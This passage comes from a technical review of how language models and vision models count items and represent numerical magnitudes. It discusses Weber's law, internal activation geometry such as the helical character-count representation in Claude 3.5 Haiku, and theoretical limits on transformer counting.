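When the models had to count, GPT-5 and Gemini made no production errors in any valid trial, Llama made one and GPT-4.1 made three. QwQ made 57, mostly by miscopying the list from its reasoning into its answer. Naming was harder, even with marks. In one trial, GPT-4.1 wrote out the word "storm" in rows of ten, numbered them up to 60, then said there were seven rows and answered 70.

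When they weren't told to count, the models almost never did. Hou and colleagues found only one production trial, by Gemini, in which a model counted. Accuracy fell, but the GPT models' and Gemini's answers stayed fairly close to the target. Llama reported too few items in the naming task and wrote too many in the production task.

Errors grew with the target in all the models, which is consistent with scalar noise, independent slips or a capacity limit. The normalised error, which is the size of the error divided by the target, helps tell these apart. If the noise is scalar, the average normalised error is about 0.8 times the Weber fraction at every target. With independent slips, it falls by roughly a factor of three between 10 and 100 items. With a capacity limit, it jumps from zero once the target exceeds the limit.

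The supplement gives normalised errors for each model and set of instructions, but only averaged over all ten targets. Forbidding the models to count raised GPT-4.1's average error from 2 to 8 per cent and Llama's from 21 to 132 per cent, but lowered QwQ's from 138 to 79 per cent. GPT-5's stayed at 5 or 6 per cent under all instructions. These averages don't show whether the normalised error was constant across targets, so the study can't support or refute Weber's law. Hou and colleagues have released the individual answers, which would allow the error to be calculated for each target. But every target was a multiple of ten, which makes a model that guesses round numbers look more accurate than it is.

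Hou and colleagues also examined Llama 70B's final-layer activations while it wrote the word "apple" repeatedly, reducing them to the few directions in which they varied most. When the model had to count "in its mind", the activations moved along a smooth curve. Their position along the main direction, which accounted for 47 per cent of the variation, rose or fell steadily with the number of words. When the model numbered the words, this movement largely disappeared, and the position along the main direction dipped at each multiple of ten. They suggest that the model does the numbered version by continuing from the last number written, without keeping a running total internally.

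The drift resembles the accumulator in theories of animal counting, and the activity of the units that followed it varied more after about 40 words. But in a row of identical words, the count and the position in the text rise together, so the drift could just as well track position.

Production tasks are harder to interpret because models also have trouble reproducing repetitive text when no number is involved. *Copying Under Repetition* (2026) reports that a Qwen3.5 model, asked to copy 300 b's, wrote 79,984 characters. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) reports that exact copying gets worse as strings become longer and more repetitive. Dai and Fan asked two models to copy their rows of letters and found the same abrupt failure as in counting. Gemini 3.7 Flash copied up to 420 items exactly, then began to leave out blocks of 50 to 200. Claude Sonnet 5 copied up to 448 exactly,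 five times its counting capacity, then wrote too many. In *SepSeq* (2026), a Qwen3 model copied sequences of up to 256 random decimals perfectly, but only 14 per cent of those with 257 to 512. A model may therefore make an error in a production task because it loses its place in repetitive text, even if it has kept track of the target number.

### Favourite answers on short lists

Operators often care about much smaller numbers, such as three violations. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) gave seven open-weight models the same 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items and asked them to state the number of items without any working. On lists of common English words, accuracy ranged from 30 per cent for OLMo 2 32B to 86 per cent for Qwen 2.5 72B.

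Qwen 2.5 32B counted every list of 10 common words correctly, but only 5 per cent of those with 11. When a list had an odd number of items, it tended to answer with a nearby even number, often 12. Qwen 2.5 14B, Gemma 2 27B and a reasoning model built on Qwen did the same. Across all types of list, these four models were 24 to 40 percentage points more accurate on lists of 10, 12 and 14 items than on lists of 11, 13 and 15. Noise that grows with the count, at whatever rate, would not explain why a model fails at 11 and recovers at 12.

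Other models showed different error patterns. OLMo's wrong answers were concentrated on a few mid-range numbers, mainly 11, 8 and 9. On common words, 99 per cent of Llama 3.1 70B's wrong answers were too low. In an extra test, Gemma 2 9B gave the same number for all the longer lists, so it did not favour even numbers as the larger Gemma did. All these patterns fit the favoured-answer profile, some with a consistent bias as well.

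Splitting the items into more tokens did not make them harder to count either. All seven models did better on random strings than on common words, by 7 to 24 percentage points, although the strings took about four times as many tokens. The strings are more distinctive, which may have helped. Ait Hou and colleagues could usually recover the correct number from the models' internal activity even when the answer was wrong, which suggests that the error arises when the models turn that number into an answer.

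Models can answer even more crudely when counting letters within words. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found that small Gemma and Qwen models usually answered "1" regardless of the word, while small Llama models spread their answers almost evenly over the possible counts.

By contrast, *The Position Curse* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the larger versions of Qwen3.5 counted lists of up to 20 letters or words almost perfectly. The 2-billion-parameter version was right 78 per cent of the time, the 4-billion version 96 per cent and the 9-billion version 100 per cent. The models answered directly, without reasoning, after seeing three solved examples that showed what the answer should look like. Counting was a control task, meant to show that trouble in finding, say, the second-to-last item did not come from an inability to count. Because the larger versions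 made almost no errors, their results are compatible with any counter whose capacity exceeds 20, and contain almost no scatter to analyse.

### Counting objects in pictures

The only direct test of scalar variability in a large AI model's counts used pictures. Testolin and colleagues (2024) plotted the spread of answers against their mean for images of one to ten objects. For GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, the slopes were 0.98 for people, 1.07 for butterflies and 1.23 for cards of simple drawings. None of these differed significantly from 1, the slope predicted by Weber's law. The slope for coloured dots was 0.73, significantly lower than 1. The image generator DALL-E 3, which had to draw a given number of objects, had slopes between 0.85 and 1.10 in all four categories. The answers from Google's Gemini did not produce a usable line in most categories.

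In some models, spread did grow roughly in proportion to number, but the range was very short and the calculation left out sizes without errors. Between five and ten objects, the standard deviation doubles under scalar noise and grows by a factor of 1.4 under independent slips. With so few sizes, a slope that doesn't differ significantly from 1 (scalar noise) may not differ significantly from one half (independent slips) either.

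The published version of this work, *Visual enumeration remains challenging for multimodal generative AI* (Testolin, Hou and Zorzi, 2025), replaces the slopes with a looser comparison. It correlates each model's table of answers with that of an imaginary person who counts perfectly up to four and has a Weber fraction of 0.15 above that. GPT-4V scored 0.92 and Gemini 0.93. But the LLaVA model, which was right only 37 per cent of the time, scored 0.85, and a Qwen model that was right 89 per cent of the time scored 0.89. Any model whose answers lie near the true number will do well on this measure, whether or not its scatter grows in proportion to the count.

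*Numerosity VLM* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the range to 100 objects, testing seven open models on 10,800 images. The four best models had an average normalised error of 0.02 for one to four objects, 0.04 for five to twenty, and about 0.17 for more than twenty. This rise seems to contradict scalar noise, which would keep normalised error constant.

The format of the test complicates this because the models picked their answers from a list. The 8.34 per cent score for random guessing implies twelve options, one for each size in the test. The sizes above 20 were 29, 46, 74 and 100, so any wrong answer for these was off by at least a quarter of the true count. The normalised error therefore mostly reflects how often the models were wrong.

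The share of correct answers is easier to interpret. From five objects upwards, neighbouring options differ by roughly similar ratios, so a counter that follows Weber's law should be about equally accurate throughout. Instead, accuracy fell from 86 per cent on sets of five to twenty objects to 52 per cent on larger sets, which means relative precision got worse with size. This was partly because all the models' answers were too low on average above 50 objects. The three weaker models mostly repeated a few fixed numbers.

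### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement is only apparent, because a test that stops below a model's capacity can't detect that limit. For example, Dai and Fan put the capacity of the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 at 35 items without reasoning, which is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' finding that it counted perfectly up to 20.

The material being counted also affects accuracy, but it is less clear why. Gemma 2 27B could count rows of up to 21 identical letters in Dai and Fan's tests, yet it was right on only 38 per cent of Ait Hou and colleagues' lists of 3 to 15 common words. One likely reason is that the words differed from one another. When Dai and Fan mixed the items to be counted with other symbols, six open-weight models were right only 10 to 48 per cent of the time, at counts they had handled easily in uniform rows. But Hou and colleagues found identical items slightly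 harder than varied ones, especially in naming. The studies also used different instructions and model versions, so the effect of variety remains unclear.

The kind of error a model can make also depends on the task. A picture presents all its objects at once, so a model can estimate how many there are, and its answers scatter around the true number. When the task is to give the exact number of items in a row of text, the model does better if it uses a counting procedure, but when that procedure fails, the answer can be far off. For comparisons of two written numbers, *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) found that a Llama model's success depended on the ratio between the numbers, as Weber's law predicts, while a Mistral model's depended more on the difference.

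The studies cover different generations of models, and newer models are better only on average. In Dai and Fan's catalogue, the median capacity was 35 for models from 2023 (only four models), 27 for 2024, 44 for 2025 and 56 for 2026. Some newer versions did worse than their predecessors. Claude Opus 4.6 counted to about 620, while Opus 4.7 counted to about 157. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 320 without reasoning, and its successor, Sonnet 5, reached 92. Someone who tested Sonnet 4.6 on 200 items and then upgraded would have replaced a model that was nearly always right at that length with one that was nearly always wrong.

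## Do networks store magnitudes on a compressed scale?

The wrong answers described so far don't seem to follow Weber's law. But a network could still store a quantity on a Weber-like scale and convert it to digits in some other way. Researchers who can record a model's activations can examine the scale directly.

Studies have looked at two kinds of quantity that are easy to confuse. The first is a number that the model reads, as when an agent's log contains the line "calls so far: 300" and the total is given in one or a few tokens. The second is a count that the model accumulates, as when the log lists 300 calls without a total. A model could place "300" correctly between "200" and "500" and still be unable to count the 300 calls in the list. The evidence for a logarithmic scale comes mainly from numbers that models read, but a silent count of calls or violations has to be accumulated.

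### Why a limited system might use a logarithmic scale

Efficient coding, which reserves most of a system's precision for common values, can produce a logarithmic scale. Suppose a system can distinguish only 30 levels and has to cover quantities from 1 to 1,000. If the levels are equally wide, each covers about 33 units, and the system can't tell the quantities from 1 to 33 apart. Equal widths would be reasonable if all quantities were equally common, but if a quantity n occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/n, about half of all occurrences fall into that lowest level.

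The levels carry the most information when each comes up equally often. With a frequency of 1/n, the share of encounters between a and b is proportional to

∫ (1/n) dn = ln b − ln a.

The ranges 1 to 10, 10 to 100 and 100 to 1,000 should therefore each have ten of the 30 levels, so the top of each level is about 1.26 times its bottom. In line with Weber's law, two quantities fall about one level apart when they differ by 26 per cent, whether they are near 10 or near 500.

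Numbers in text come close to this distribution. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli extracted about six million whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 from web documents and found that their frequency fell as 1/n^0.77. He regards this as close enough to 1/n to produce roughly logarithmic spacing. But if each level must come up equally often, efficient coding predicts spacing by exactly n^0.23, which is somewhat less compressed than a logarithmic scale. It gives the range from 100 to 1,000 nearly three times as many levels as the range from 1 to 10, while a logarithmic scale would give both ranges the same number.

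It is also unclear whether the argument applies to a transformer, which has thousands of numbers available at every token and no nerve cells that need energy. Cacioli asked whether the statistics of text alone could produce a logarithmic scale, without the limits of a brain.

### Numbers that a model reads

Cacioli preregistered the study, recording his hypotheses and pass marks before he collected the data. He chose 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 and placed each in five short sentences, such as "The number 300 is a quantity". He ran the sentences through two models, Llama 3 with about 8 billion parameters and Mistral with about 7 billion. At each layer, he recorded the residual stream at the number and averaged it over the five sentences, which gave one point per number in a 4,096-dimensional space.

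He then measured the distances between these points for all 325 pairs of numbers. A linear scale puts 700 and 1,000 much farther apart than 1 and 10, and a logarithmic scale does the reverse. He used representational similarity analysis to test which scale's ranking of the distances was closer to the model's. In Llama's best layers, the rank correlation was 0.93 to 0.96 for the logarithmic scale and 0.51 to 0.69 for the linear one. The logarithmic scale fitted better in all 16 of the later layers he examined, in both models, and for durations and physical distances too.

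Cacioli acknowledges that ranks can't distinguish a logarithm from other smooth compressions. When he fitted the distances with a power of n, the best exponent was about 0.01, which makes the curve nearly logarithmic. This compression is stronger than efficient coding would predict from the frequencies of the numbers, so efficient coding may not fully explain it.

The models' choices followed Weber's law much less clearly. Cacioli asked the models which of two quantities was larger when the two were written in different forms, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Llama's estimated Weber fraction was 0.20, within the human range, but with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.36. A Qwen model that Cacioli added later had a fraction of 0.18, with an interval from 0.04 to 1.53. Mistral's was 0.53. Mistral also scored 50 per cent when both quantities were in ordinary digits, because it favoured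 one answer position regardless of the numbers. Its internal spacing was as logarithmic as Llama's, so the spacing alone doesn't produce a usable comparison.

Even Llama's Weber fraction of 0.20 should be treated with caution, because its accuracy depended on the ratio far less than Weber-like noise would produce. Someone with that Weber fraction would be right about 57 per cent of the time when the larger quantity is 1.05 times the smaller, and almost always when it is three times the smaller. Llama's accuracy rose only from 75 to 89 per cent over the same range.

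Cacioli also tested whether the models use the logarithmic scale when they compare quantities. He found the direction in the residual stream that best predicted the logarithm of the number, pushed the activations along it, and compared the change in the answer's probability with the change from pushes in ten random directions. In Llama's layer 5, where the logarithmic pattern was modest, the push changed the probability by 2.8 percentage points on average, about four times as much as a random push. In layer 23, where the pattern was strongest, it had only 1.2 times the effect of a random push. The difference between layers was smaller in Mistral, where the push had 2.9 times the effect of a random push in an early layer and 2.3 times in a late one.

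This analysis was exploratory. The preregistered version used pairs of plain digits, which the models compared almost perfectly, so a push had little room to change their answers. The direction is also uncertain, because a formula with 4,096 weights can fit 26 numbers perfectly in many ways. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model uses whichever part of it has the tidiest scale.

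### What the spread between sentences measures

For his other preregistered study, Cacioli reused the activations from Llama and Mistral, along with those from a version of Llama without instruction training. This time he measured how far the five points for each number, one per sentence, lay from their average. He reasoned that the log-log slope of this spread would be 1 under scalar variability.

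The spread shrank by 7 to 10 per cent for each tenfold increase in the number (slopes between −0.03 and −0.05). Along the direction that best separated small numbers from large ones, the slopes were between −0.09 and −0.21. When Cacioli subtracted the average effect of each sentence before measuring the spread, the decline almost vanished. He concluded that the models space numbers as biological number systems do, but that their noise changes with magnitude in the opposite direction.

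That conclusion depends on the scale. Suppose the number n has position f(n) on the internal scale, with a spread of s(n) around it. To convert the spread into an error in the number itself, divide by the steepness of the scale:

SD of the number read off ≈ s(n) / f′(n).

On a linear scale, the steepness is the same everywhere, so scalar variability requires a spread that grows with n, as Cacioli assumed. On a logarithmic scale, the steepness is 1/n and the SD is n times the spread, so a constant spread is enough. Cacioli's earlier study favoured the logarithmic scale. On that scale, a spread with a slope of −0.04 makes the SD grow as n^0.96, and a slope of −0.19 makes it grow as n^0.81. Both exponents are fairly close to the 1 that Weber's law requires, if the spread is a fair measure of noise.

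Whether it is fair to treat the spread as noise depends on how later layers decode the number. The spread measures how far the surrounding words shift the number's position. It does not come from chance, because a transformer that processes the same text twice computes the same activations, apart from tiny rounding differences. But for a later layer that decodes the number in the same way in every sentence, these shifts would act like noise. They don't show what errors a model makes while adding up a list, because these sentences don't require any addition.

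The spread may have little to do with magnitude. It correlated at about 0.84 with how often each number occurs in web text. Cacioli suggests that common numbers, which are mostly small, appear in more varied contexts and so have more varied representations. The estimate of the spread for each number is also rough, because it comes from only five sentences. The spread fell in all 48 combinations of model and layer, but these are far from 48 independent tests because each layer builds on the one before.

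### Straight lines, circles and digits

Cacioli's review of this work cites a different conclusion about the same kind of number. In 2025, Fangwei Zhu and colleagues used linear probes and concluded that language models encode numbers linearly. Both findings can be true, because a linear probe tests whether a weighted sum of activations can recover the number, not how far apart the model's representations of numbers are. If one direction in the residual stream carried ln n and another carried n/10,000, then between 1 and 1,000 the first would vary by 6.9 and the second by only 0.1. The distances would look logarithmic, yet a probe could read n perfectly from the second direction. The result also depends on which quantity the probe predicts. The probes in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026), for instance, predict the number's base-two logarithm.

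Codes that treat digits separately pose a bigger challenge to the idea of a compressed scale. Amit Levy and Mor Geva reported in 2025 that models place each decimal digit on a circle. In such a code, 299 and 300 differ in all three digits, while 300 and 800 differ in only one.

Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, studied a related code in Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model questions such as which month comes four months after June. Earlier work had found that the model adds the two numbers, here 6 for June and 4, using circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. On the circle with period 10, the numbers 3, 13 and 23 share one position. The model was always right when the sum was 12 or less, but it was right only 36 per cent of the time across sums up to 96.

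Todd and colleagues then trained the model to bring its internal points closer to ideal circles, without showing it any correct answers. Accuracy rose to 73 per cent, about as much as with ordinary training on the answers. But copying the improved circles into the original model raised its accuracy only to 37 per cent, so the training must also have changed something outside the circles.

Cacioli found that the number of digits explained 8 to 15 per cent of the variance in the distances, while the logarithm explained 55 to 63 per cent. But this test didn't check whether numbers shared the same digits. Of his 26 numbers, all those above nine ended in 0 or 5, so the test had little chance of detecting a circular representation of the final digit. A model may well have both a rough logarithmic scale and an exact digit code.

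The logarithmic scale may also depend on the numbers appearing in simple sentences. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) sorted numbers from ordinary web text by order of magnitude, from units up to hundreds of millions. In two Gemma models and one Qwen model, the average activations for these groups did not line up in order. It took four or five directions to capture 90 per cent of the variation among the averages, and in the Gemma models none of the components they examined rose or fell steadily with magnitude. Linear probes could still partly recover the order of magnitude from new text. Numbers in web text can be prices, dates or page numbers, and this variety may obscure a scale that is easy to see when every number appears in the same five sentences.

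### How Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters

The most detailed study of a count that a model accumulates is *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which worked out how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks. Many emails, court rulings and source files break their lines at a fixed width. To continue such a text, a model has to predict a line break whenever the next word would not fit, but its tokens carry no label showing how many characters they contain. The researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model usually put its breaks in the right places.

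In the main example, the line width is 50 characters and the current line has reached 42, which leaves eight. The next word, "aluminum" with its space and full stop, needs ten, so the model has to work out that eight is less than ten.

The model first estimates the length of the line so far. Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, which weigh the earlier tokens independently of one another. At the start of a line, the counting heads in the first layer give most of their weight to the last line break. After a few tokens, they spread their weight over the recent text, and different heads switch at different points. Each head therefore gives a rough token count, which is converted to characters at about four per token and adjusted for unusually long or short tokens. Together, five of these heads predict the character count with an R² of 0.93, where 1 would be perfect. Adding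 heads from the second layer raises the R² to 0.97.

The network spreads the character count over many components. Gurnee and colleagues used a second network to break the activations into features, patterns that tend to occur separately, and found ten that follow the count. Each is active over a limited range of counts, and the ranges overlap, so two are usually active at once. In the example, one feature covers roughly 35 to 55 characters and another 45 to 65. The ranges widen at higher counts, which the researchers compare with how animal brains represent number.

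They also averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. These averages follow a twisting, helix-like path, and six dimensions capture 95 per cent of their variation. On a straight line, 150 positions would either lie very close together or need very large activations at the far end. The path curves through several dimensions, which keeps neighbouring counts apart without extending as far in any one direction. A linear probe can still read the count with an R² of 0.985, which again shows that a probe can succeed even when the counts don't lie on a straight line.

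Next, the model compares the count with the width of the line. The token for each line break encodes the length of the line it ended, on a similar curved path. Some attention heads rotate the two paths relative to each other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. Such a head attends strongly to the previous line break only when the current line is nearly full. A single head could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but several heads with different offsets can.

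Finally, the model combines the remaining space with the length of the word it is about to write. It represents these two quantities along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't.

The interventions show that the model uses this count, and they are much stronger evidence than a probe can give. When Gurnee and colleagues deleted the six dimensions, the model's predictions became much worse at line breaks and hardly changed elsewhere. When they replaced the pattern for 42 characters with the average pattern for other counts, they could change whether the model broke the line.

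Gurnee and colleagues could also disrupt the count by inserting certain characters into the example. The symbols @@, which mark the start of a new section in records of code changes, drew some counting heads away from the previous line break and made the model less likely to break the line. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect, but a few others were also disruptive, mostly code symbols and delimiters, which are common in agents' logs.

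The widening features suggest compression, though probably much less than a logarithm would give. If ten features were spaced logarithmically from 1 to 150, each centre would be about 1.7 times the previous one, so the centre after 45 would be near 75. In the example, it is at about 55. A curve with evenly spaced counts also fits the path nearly as well as the best description with the same number of dimensions. Near-even spacing is reasonable under efficient coding, because a 70-character line includes both position 6 and position 60, and low positions are more common only because some lines are short.

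### The same curve in open models

Several groups have looked for the same mechanism in open-weight models. In T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), linear probes on text wrapped at 150 characters predicted the character count with an R² of 0.87 in Gemma 2 9B, 0.85 in Qwen3 8B and 0.79 in Llama 3.1 8B, but only 0.36 in the much older GPT-2. Size was not the main reason, since the largest GPT-2 model predicted 20 per cent of line breaks correctly, compared with 64 per cent for the smaller Pythia-410m. T-Tech suspects that the training text made the difference, because a model can learn to predict line breaks only from documents with fixed line widths.

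T-Tech also measured how far the path turns with each additional character. In Llama, it turned about 1.9 degrees per character, and a straight line fit the accumulated angle with an R² of 0.98. If the angle had followed the logarithm of the count, the line's R² would have been only about 0.8. Qwen's results were almost the same. Character counts therefore seem to be spaced almost evenly in these models, unlike the numbers in Cacioli's sentences.

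Unlike T-Tech, Todd and colleagues intervened in the model they studied. They found a helix in layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B, with three directions capturing 97 per cent of the variation between the average activations. Deleting these directions sharply increased the model's errors, while deleting three random directions made almost no difference. For widths up to 300 characters, the unmodified model was off by 13.5 characters on average. It did worse on wider lines, but this is not evidence for Weber's law, because an average error doesn't separate bias from scatter. Todd and colleagues also suggest another explanation, that the helix is less accurate at large widths because such lines are rare in training text.

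In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari followed a small transformer as it learned to break lines. Early in training, deleting the directions that would later hold the count had no effect. As the path formed, the same deletion did more and more damage, and the model began to break lines accurately at about the same time.

Models use this mechanism for more than line breaks. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) found in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* that Llama 3.1 70B compares its current position with a target length when it writes a sentence with a fixed number of words. The geometry has the same form as in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Llama uses the same components in various other tasks. But in all of these tasks, the model tracks its progress through a stretch of text. To count violations in a log, it would also have to pick out the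 relevant events and ignore everything between them.

### When high counts crowd together

*Count Me If You Can* (Bai and Mehrotra, ICML 2026) examined counting failures more directly, in two models with around 30 billion parameters. Small counts formed clean, well-separated paths. At high counts, the average activations for neighbouring numbers were three to six times closer together and became unstable near the output. A linear probe could still recover the count when the model answered wrongly, so the count was present but harder for the model to use.

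If high counts are three to six times closer together than low ones, that would fit a logarithmic scale, on which the gap between n and n + 1 is roughly 1/n. On that scale, the gap between 40 and 41 is about a quarter of the gap between 10 and 11. But many other compressed scales would produce the same crowding, so the comparison can't show that the scale is logarithmic. Crowding also doesn't cause errors by itself. If the spread around each count shrank as much as the gaps did, a model could tell 40 from 41 as easily as 10 from 11.

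Bai and Mehrotra traced part of the problem to the components of late layers that process each position separately. Suppressing some of these components improved accuracy on high counts by up to 20 per cent without lowering accuracy on low counts.

A similar repair worked less well on lists of 3 to 15 items. Ait Hou and colleagues reversed the output of one such late component and halved its strength. This corrected 20 to 25 per cent of two Qwen models' wrong answers on lists with an odd number of items, but only about 5 per cent of Gemma 2 27B's. In Qwen, it corrected 84 wrong answers but made 182 correct ones wrong. The result suggests that late layers fail in different ways in different models. It doesn't contradict Bai and Mehrotra's account of high counts, because these lists are short.

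### Noise from limited capacity

The origin of Weber-like noise is hard to study in language models because nothing in them obviously limits precision. In *A Rate-Distortion Perspective on the Emergence of Number Sense*, D'Amato, Nuzzi and colleagues (2025) set the limit themselves. They trained a network to compress pictures of 1 to 50 black squares into a short code and rebuild the pictures from it. According to rate-distortion theory, the less information the code can carry, the less accurate the rebuilt pictures will be. The network's code is partly random, and they trained versions that could carry from 50 to 5,000 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). They estimate that an exact description of the fullest pictures needs about 511 nats.

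None of these networks was given the number of squares during training. Afterwards, a simple readout used the code to judge whether a picture had more or fewer than 25 squares. The Weber fraction was 0.39 with the smallest capacity and fell smoothly to 0.11 with the largest. When D'Amato and colleagues also trained the network to report the number, the fraction was 0.25 with the smallest capacity and 0.05 with the largest.

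Tight capacity therefore made the sense of number less precise with either kind of training. But the network with a Weber fraction of 0.11 had nearly ten times the capacity that an exact description requires. It probably remained imprecise because it had learned to reproduce pixels and was not rewarded for keeping number easy to read. Training on the number more than halved the Weber fraction at the same capacity.

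These figures measure the noise near only one number. Showing that the noise is proportional to the number would require finding the same Weber fraction at several sizes. On a separate set of images, with 14 as the reference, the largest network's fraction was 0.12. If the noise had grown with the square root of the number, a fraction of 0.11 at 25 would have become about 0.15 at 14. The result is closer to Weber's law, although the images differed and D'Amato and colleagues had retrained the readout.

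A network can thus have a compressed scale without proportional noise, or proportional noise without a compressed scale. For example, errors are equally large at every count if the positions are logarithmic and their spread shrinks as 1/n, but they follow Weber's law if the positions are evenly spaced and their spread grows in proportion to n. Cacioli measured both the spacing and a stand-in for the noise for numbers in sentences, but for accumulated counts, the spacing is much better known than the noise. Gurnee and colleagues report that their early-layer probes missed the character count by about five, but this is one figure for all counts from 1 to 150. The probes responded to wider ranges at higher counts, so the error probably grows with the count, though it could grow proportionally or much more slowly.

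## Why do transformers lose count?

To report a count, a transformer has to combine evidence from all the items into an internal quantity, then turn that quantity into the right digits. Attention makes the first step awkward because it averages information rather than summing it. The second step can fail even on lists of ten items.

### Averages instead of sums

Attention assigns weights to earlier positions using a function called softmax, which makes the weights positive and sum to 1, so attention's output is always a weighted average.

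Suppose a log contains n tokens, k of which mark a violation. Each violation token holds a 1 and every other token holds a 0. An attention head that gives all the tokens the same weight produces

(1/n) × (k × 1 + (n − k) × 0) = k/n.

Three violations in 100 tokens average 0.03 per token, and so do six in 200. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that repeating a whole text doubles every count but leaves every average the same. A transformer without positional information must therefore give the same answer for both versions. It can compute the share of tokens that are violations, but it needs some measure of length to compute how many there are.

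One way to get that measure is from a token that appears exactly once, such as the marker that many models place at the start of a text. In a row of n identical items and one marker, a head with equal weights gives the marker a weight of 1/(n + 1). This signal depends on n, so later layers could in principle recover n from it. But it changes less and less as the row gets longer:

1/(n + 1) − 1/(n + 2) = 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)).

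The gap is about 0.0076 between 10 and 11 items, and about 0.0001 between 100 and 101. Making the row ten times as long therefore makes the gap nearly 80 times smaller.

### How rounding would limit the count

Small gaps matter because computers round numbers. Many language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps eight significant binary digits. It can store very small numbers, but each differs from the next by 0.4 to 0.8 per cent of its value. The signals for n and n + 1 items differ by about 1/n of their value, which is always enough to keep neighbouring counts apart up to 126 items. Above about 256, the difference is always smaller than the format's spacing, so neighbouring counts regularly round to the same value. If we round 1/(n + 1) to bfloat16 for each n, the first neighbours to get the same value are 189 and 190. At 1,000 items, about eight neighbouring counts share each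 value, and at 10,000 about 48 do.

This would be a Weber-like limit, because the smallest difference the network could detect would be a roughly fixed fraction of the count. That fraction would be below 1 per cent, far smaller than the fraction for a person's sense of number. Unlike a person's errors, the network's errors would not vary from trial to trial, because rounding gives the same result every time.

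The limit applies only to a network that stores the count as a single number. Claude 3.5 Haiku spreads its character count over six dimensions, and several coarse signals together can specify a finer value, as the two hands of a clock do. Rounding also can't explain why switching from commas to section signs cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's capacity so sharply, because the arithmetic is equally precise in both cases.

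### What theorems say about counting

Yehudai and colleagues describe two ways for a transformer to count how often a text's last token appears in that text.

The first method gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction. Averaging then produces a histogram, with each token's share along its own direction, and the network can multiply a share by the text's length to get an exact count. This requires at least as many dimensions as tokens in the vocabulary. Qwen3-8B has 4,096 dimensions and about 152,000 tokens, so the directions have to overlap. Once the vocabulary is at least twice the number of dimensions, the method's error on some texts grows at least as fast as the square root of the length.

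The second way is for a head to attend only to tokens that match the last one. If there are c matches, each gets a weight of about 1/c, and the MLP, the part of each layer that processes each position separately, has to turn 1/c back into c. Yehudai and colleagues prove that the MLP's width must grow in proportion to the length of the text, so no network of fixed size can use this method at every length.

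They also prove a more general limit. Take a transformer with L layers, H heads per layer, d dimensions and a vocabulary of m tokens. Let R be the maximum size of its token vectors, and let K₁ and K₂ limit how much its attention and its MLPs can amplify a difference. Then there is a text of N + 1 tokens on which its count is wrong by at least

N/2 − (H K₁ K₂)ᴸ R / (m^(1/d) − 1).

The theorem is informative only when the second term is smaller than the first. For Qwen3-8B, m^(1/d) − 1 is about 0.003, so dividing by it multiplies the rest of the term by about 340. The model has 32 heads and 36 layers, which makes (32 K₁ K₂)³⁶ extremely large unless K₁ K₂ is very small. The theorem therefore rules out very little for a model of this size. It does show that a network with small weights cannot count well over a large vocabulary.

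Yehudai and colleagues trained small transformers, with 16 to 64 dimensions, and found that errors rose as the vocabulary grew, until the models did no better than always guessing the average count. More layers and heads delayed this but did not prevent it. Models trained on texts of 50 tokens also failed abruptly on longer ones.

Vocabulary can't explain the capacities that Dai and Fan measured, however, because their rows contained only two kinds of token, a letter and a comma. Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*, examine a case much closer to this. Their network has one attention layer with one head, and it counts the spaces in a text where all letters are the same symbol. A boundary token at the end collects the average, with γ times the weight of a space. In the simplest version, a row of n spaces produces n/(n + γ), and multiplying by γ gives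 the estimate

γn/(n + γ) = n − n²/(n + γ).

Rounding gives the right count only if the shortfall, n²/(n + γ), is less than one half. Counting to 100 therefore requires the boundary token to have more than 19,900 times the weight of a space, and counting to 1,000 requires about two million times. Shaffy and colleagues prove that γ has to grow with the square of the highest count, whatever the details of the construction. The network then has to amplify tiny differences by a similar factor.

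Most transformers also use layer normalisation, which rescales the list of numbers at a position to a standard size, discarding its overall magnitude. The effect on counting depends on where this happens and whether the network learns the scaling. To count up to L without normalisation, the largest weight vector must grow in proportion to L. With normalisation after attention, it must grow as L^1.5 if the scaling is fixed, but only as L^0.75 if the scaling is learned. With fixed normalisation before attention, no weights can count beyond a limit of the order of e^√d, where d is the number of dimensions. Learned scaling removes this limit, and even with fixed scaling it matters only in tiny networks, because e^√d is about 55 for 16 dimensions but about 6 × 10²⁷ for 4,096.

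These growth rates apply when the network produces a single number and rounds it. A language model instead scores every token in its vocabulary and usually picks the one with the highest score. This is closer to another case in the same paper, where each count has its own output vector. In that case, the weights can stay small at any length, but the winning score's lead shrinks as the length grows. In the networks the researchers trained, the smallest lead was about 0.001 for counts up to 100 and about 0.000001 for counts up to 1,000. Rounding in 16-bit arithmetic could easily erase leads this small.

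Shaffy and colleagues suggest that a model trained up to a certain length may have weights only large enough for that length. In the simplest version above, this would produce a sharp boundary, because once the shortfall passes one half at a particular count, every longer row gets a wrong answer. The answer would be about 2 too low at twice the limit and between 4 and 5 too low at three times the limit. Real models do have sharp boundaries and many small errors, but this mechanism would not produce answers that are exactly 100 too low. The theorems also assume exact arithmetic and a single layer with no MLP, and the researchers offer their explanation only as a hypothesis for larger models.

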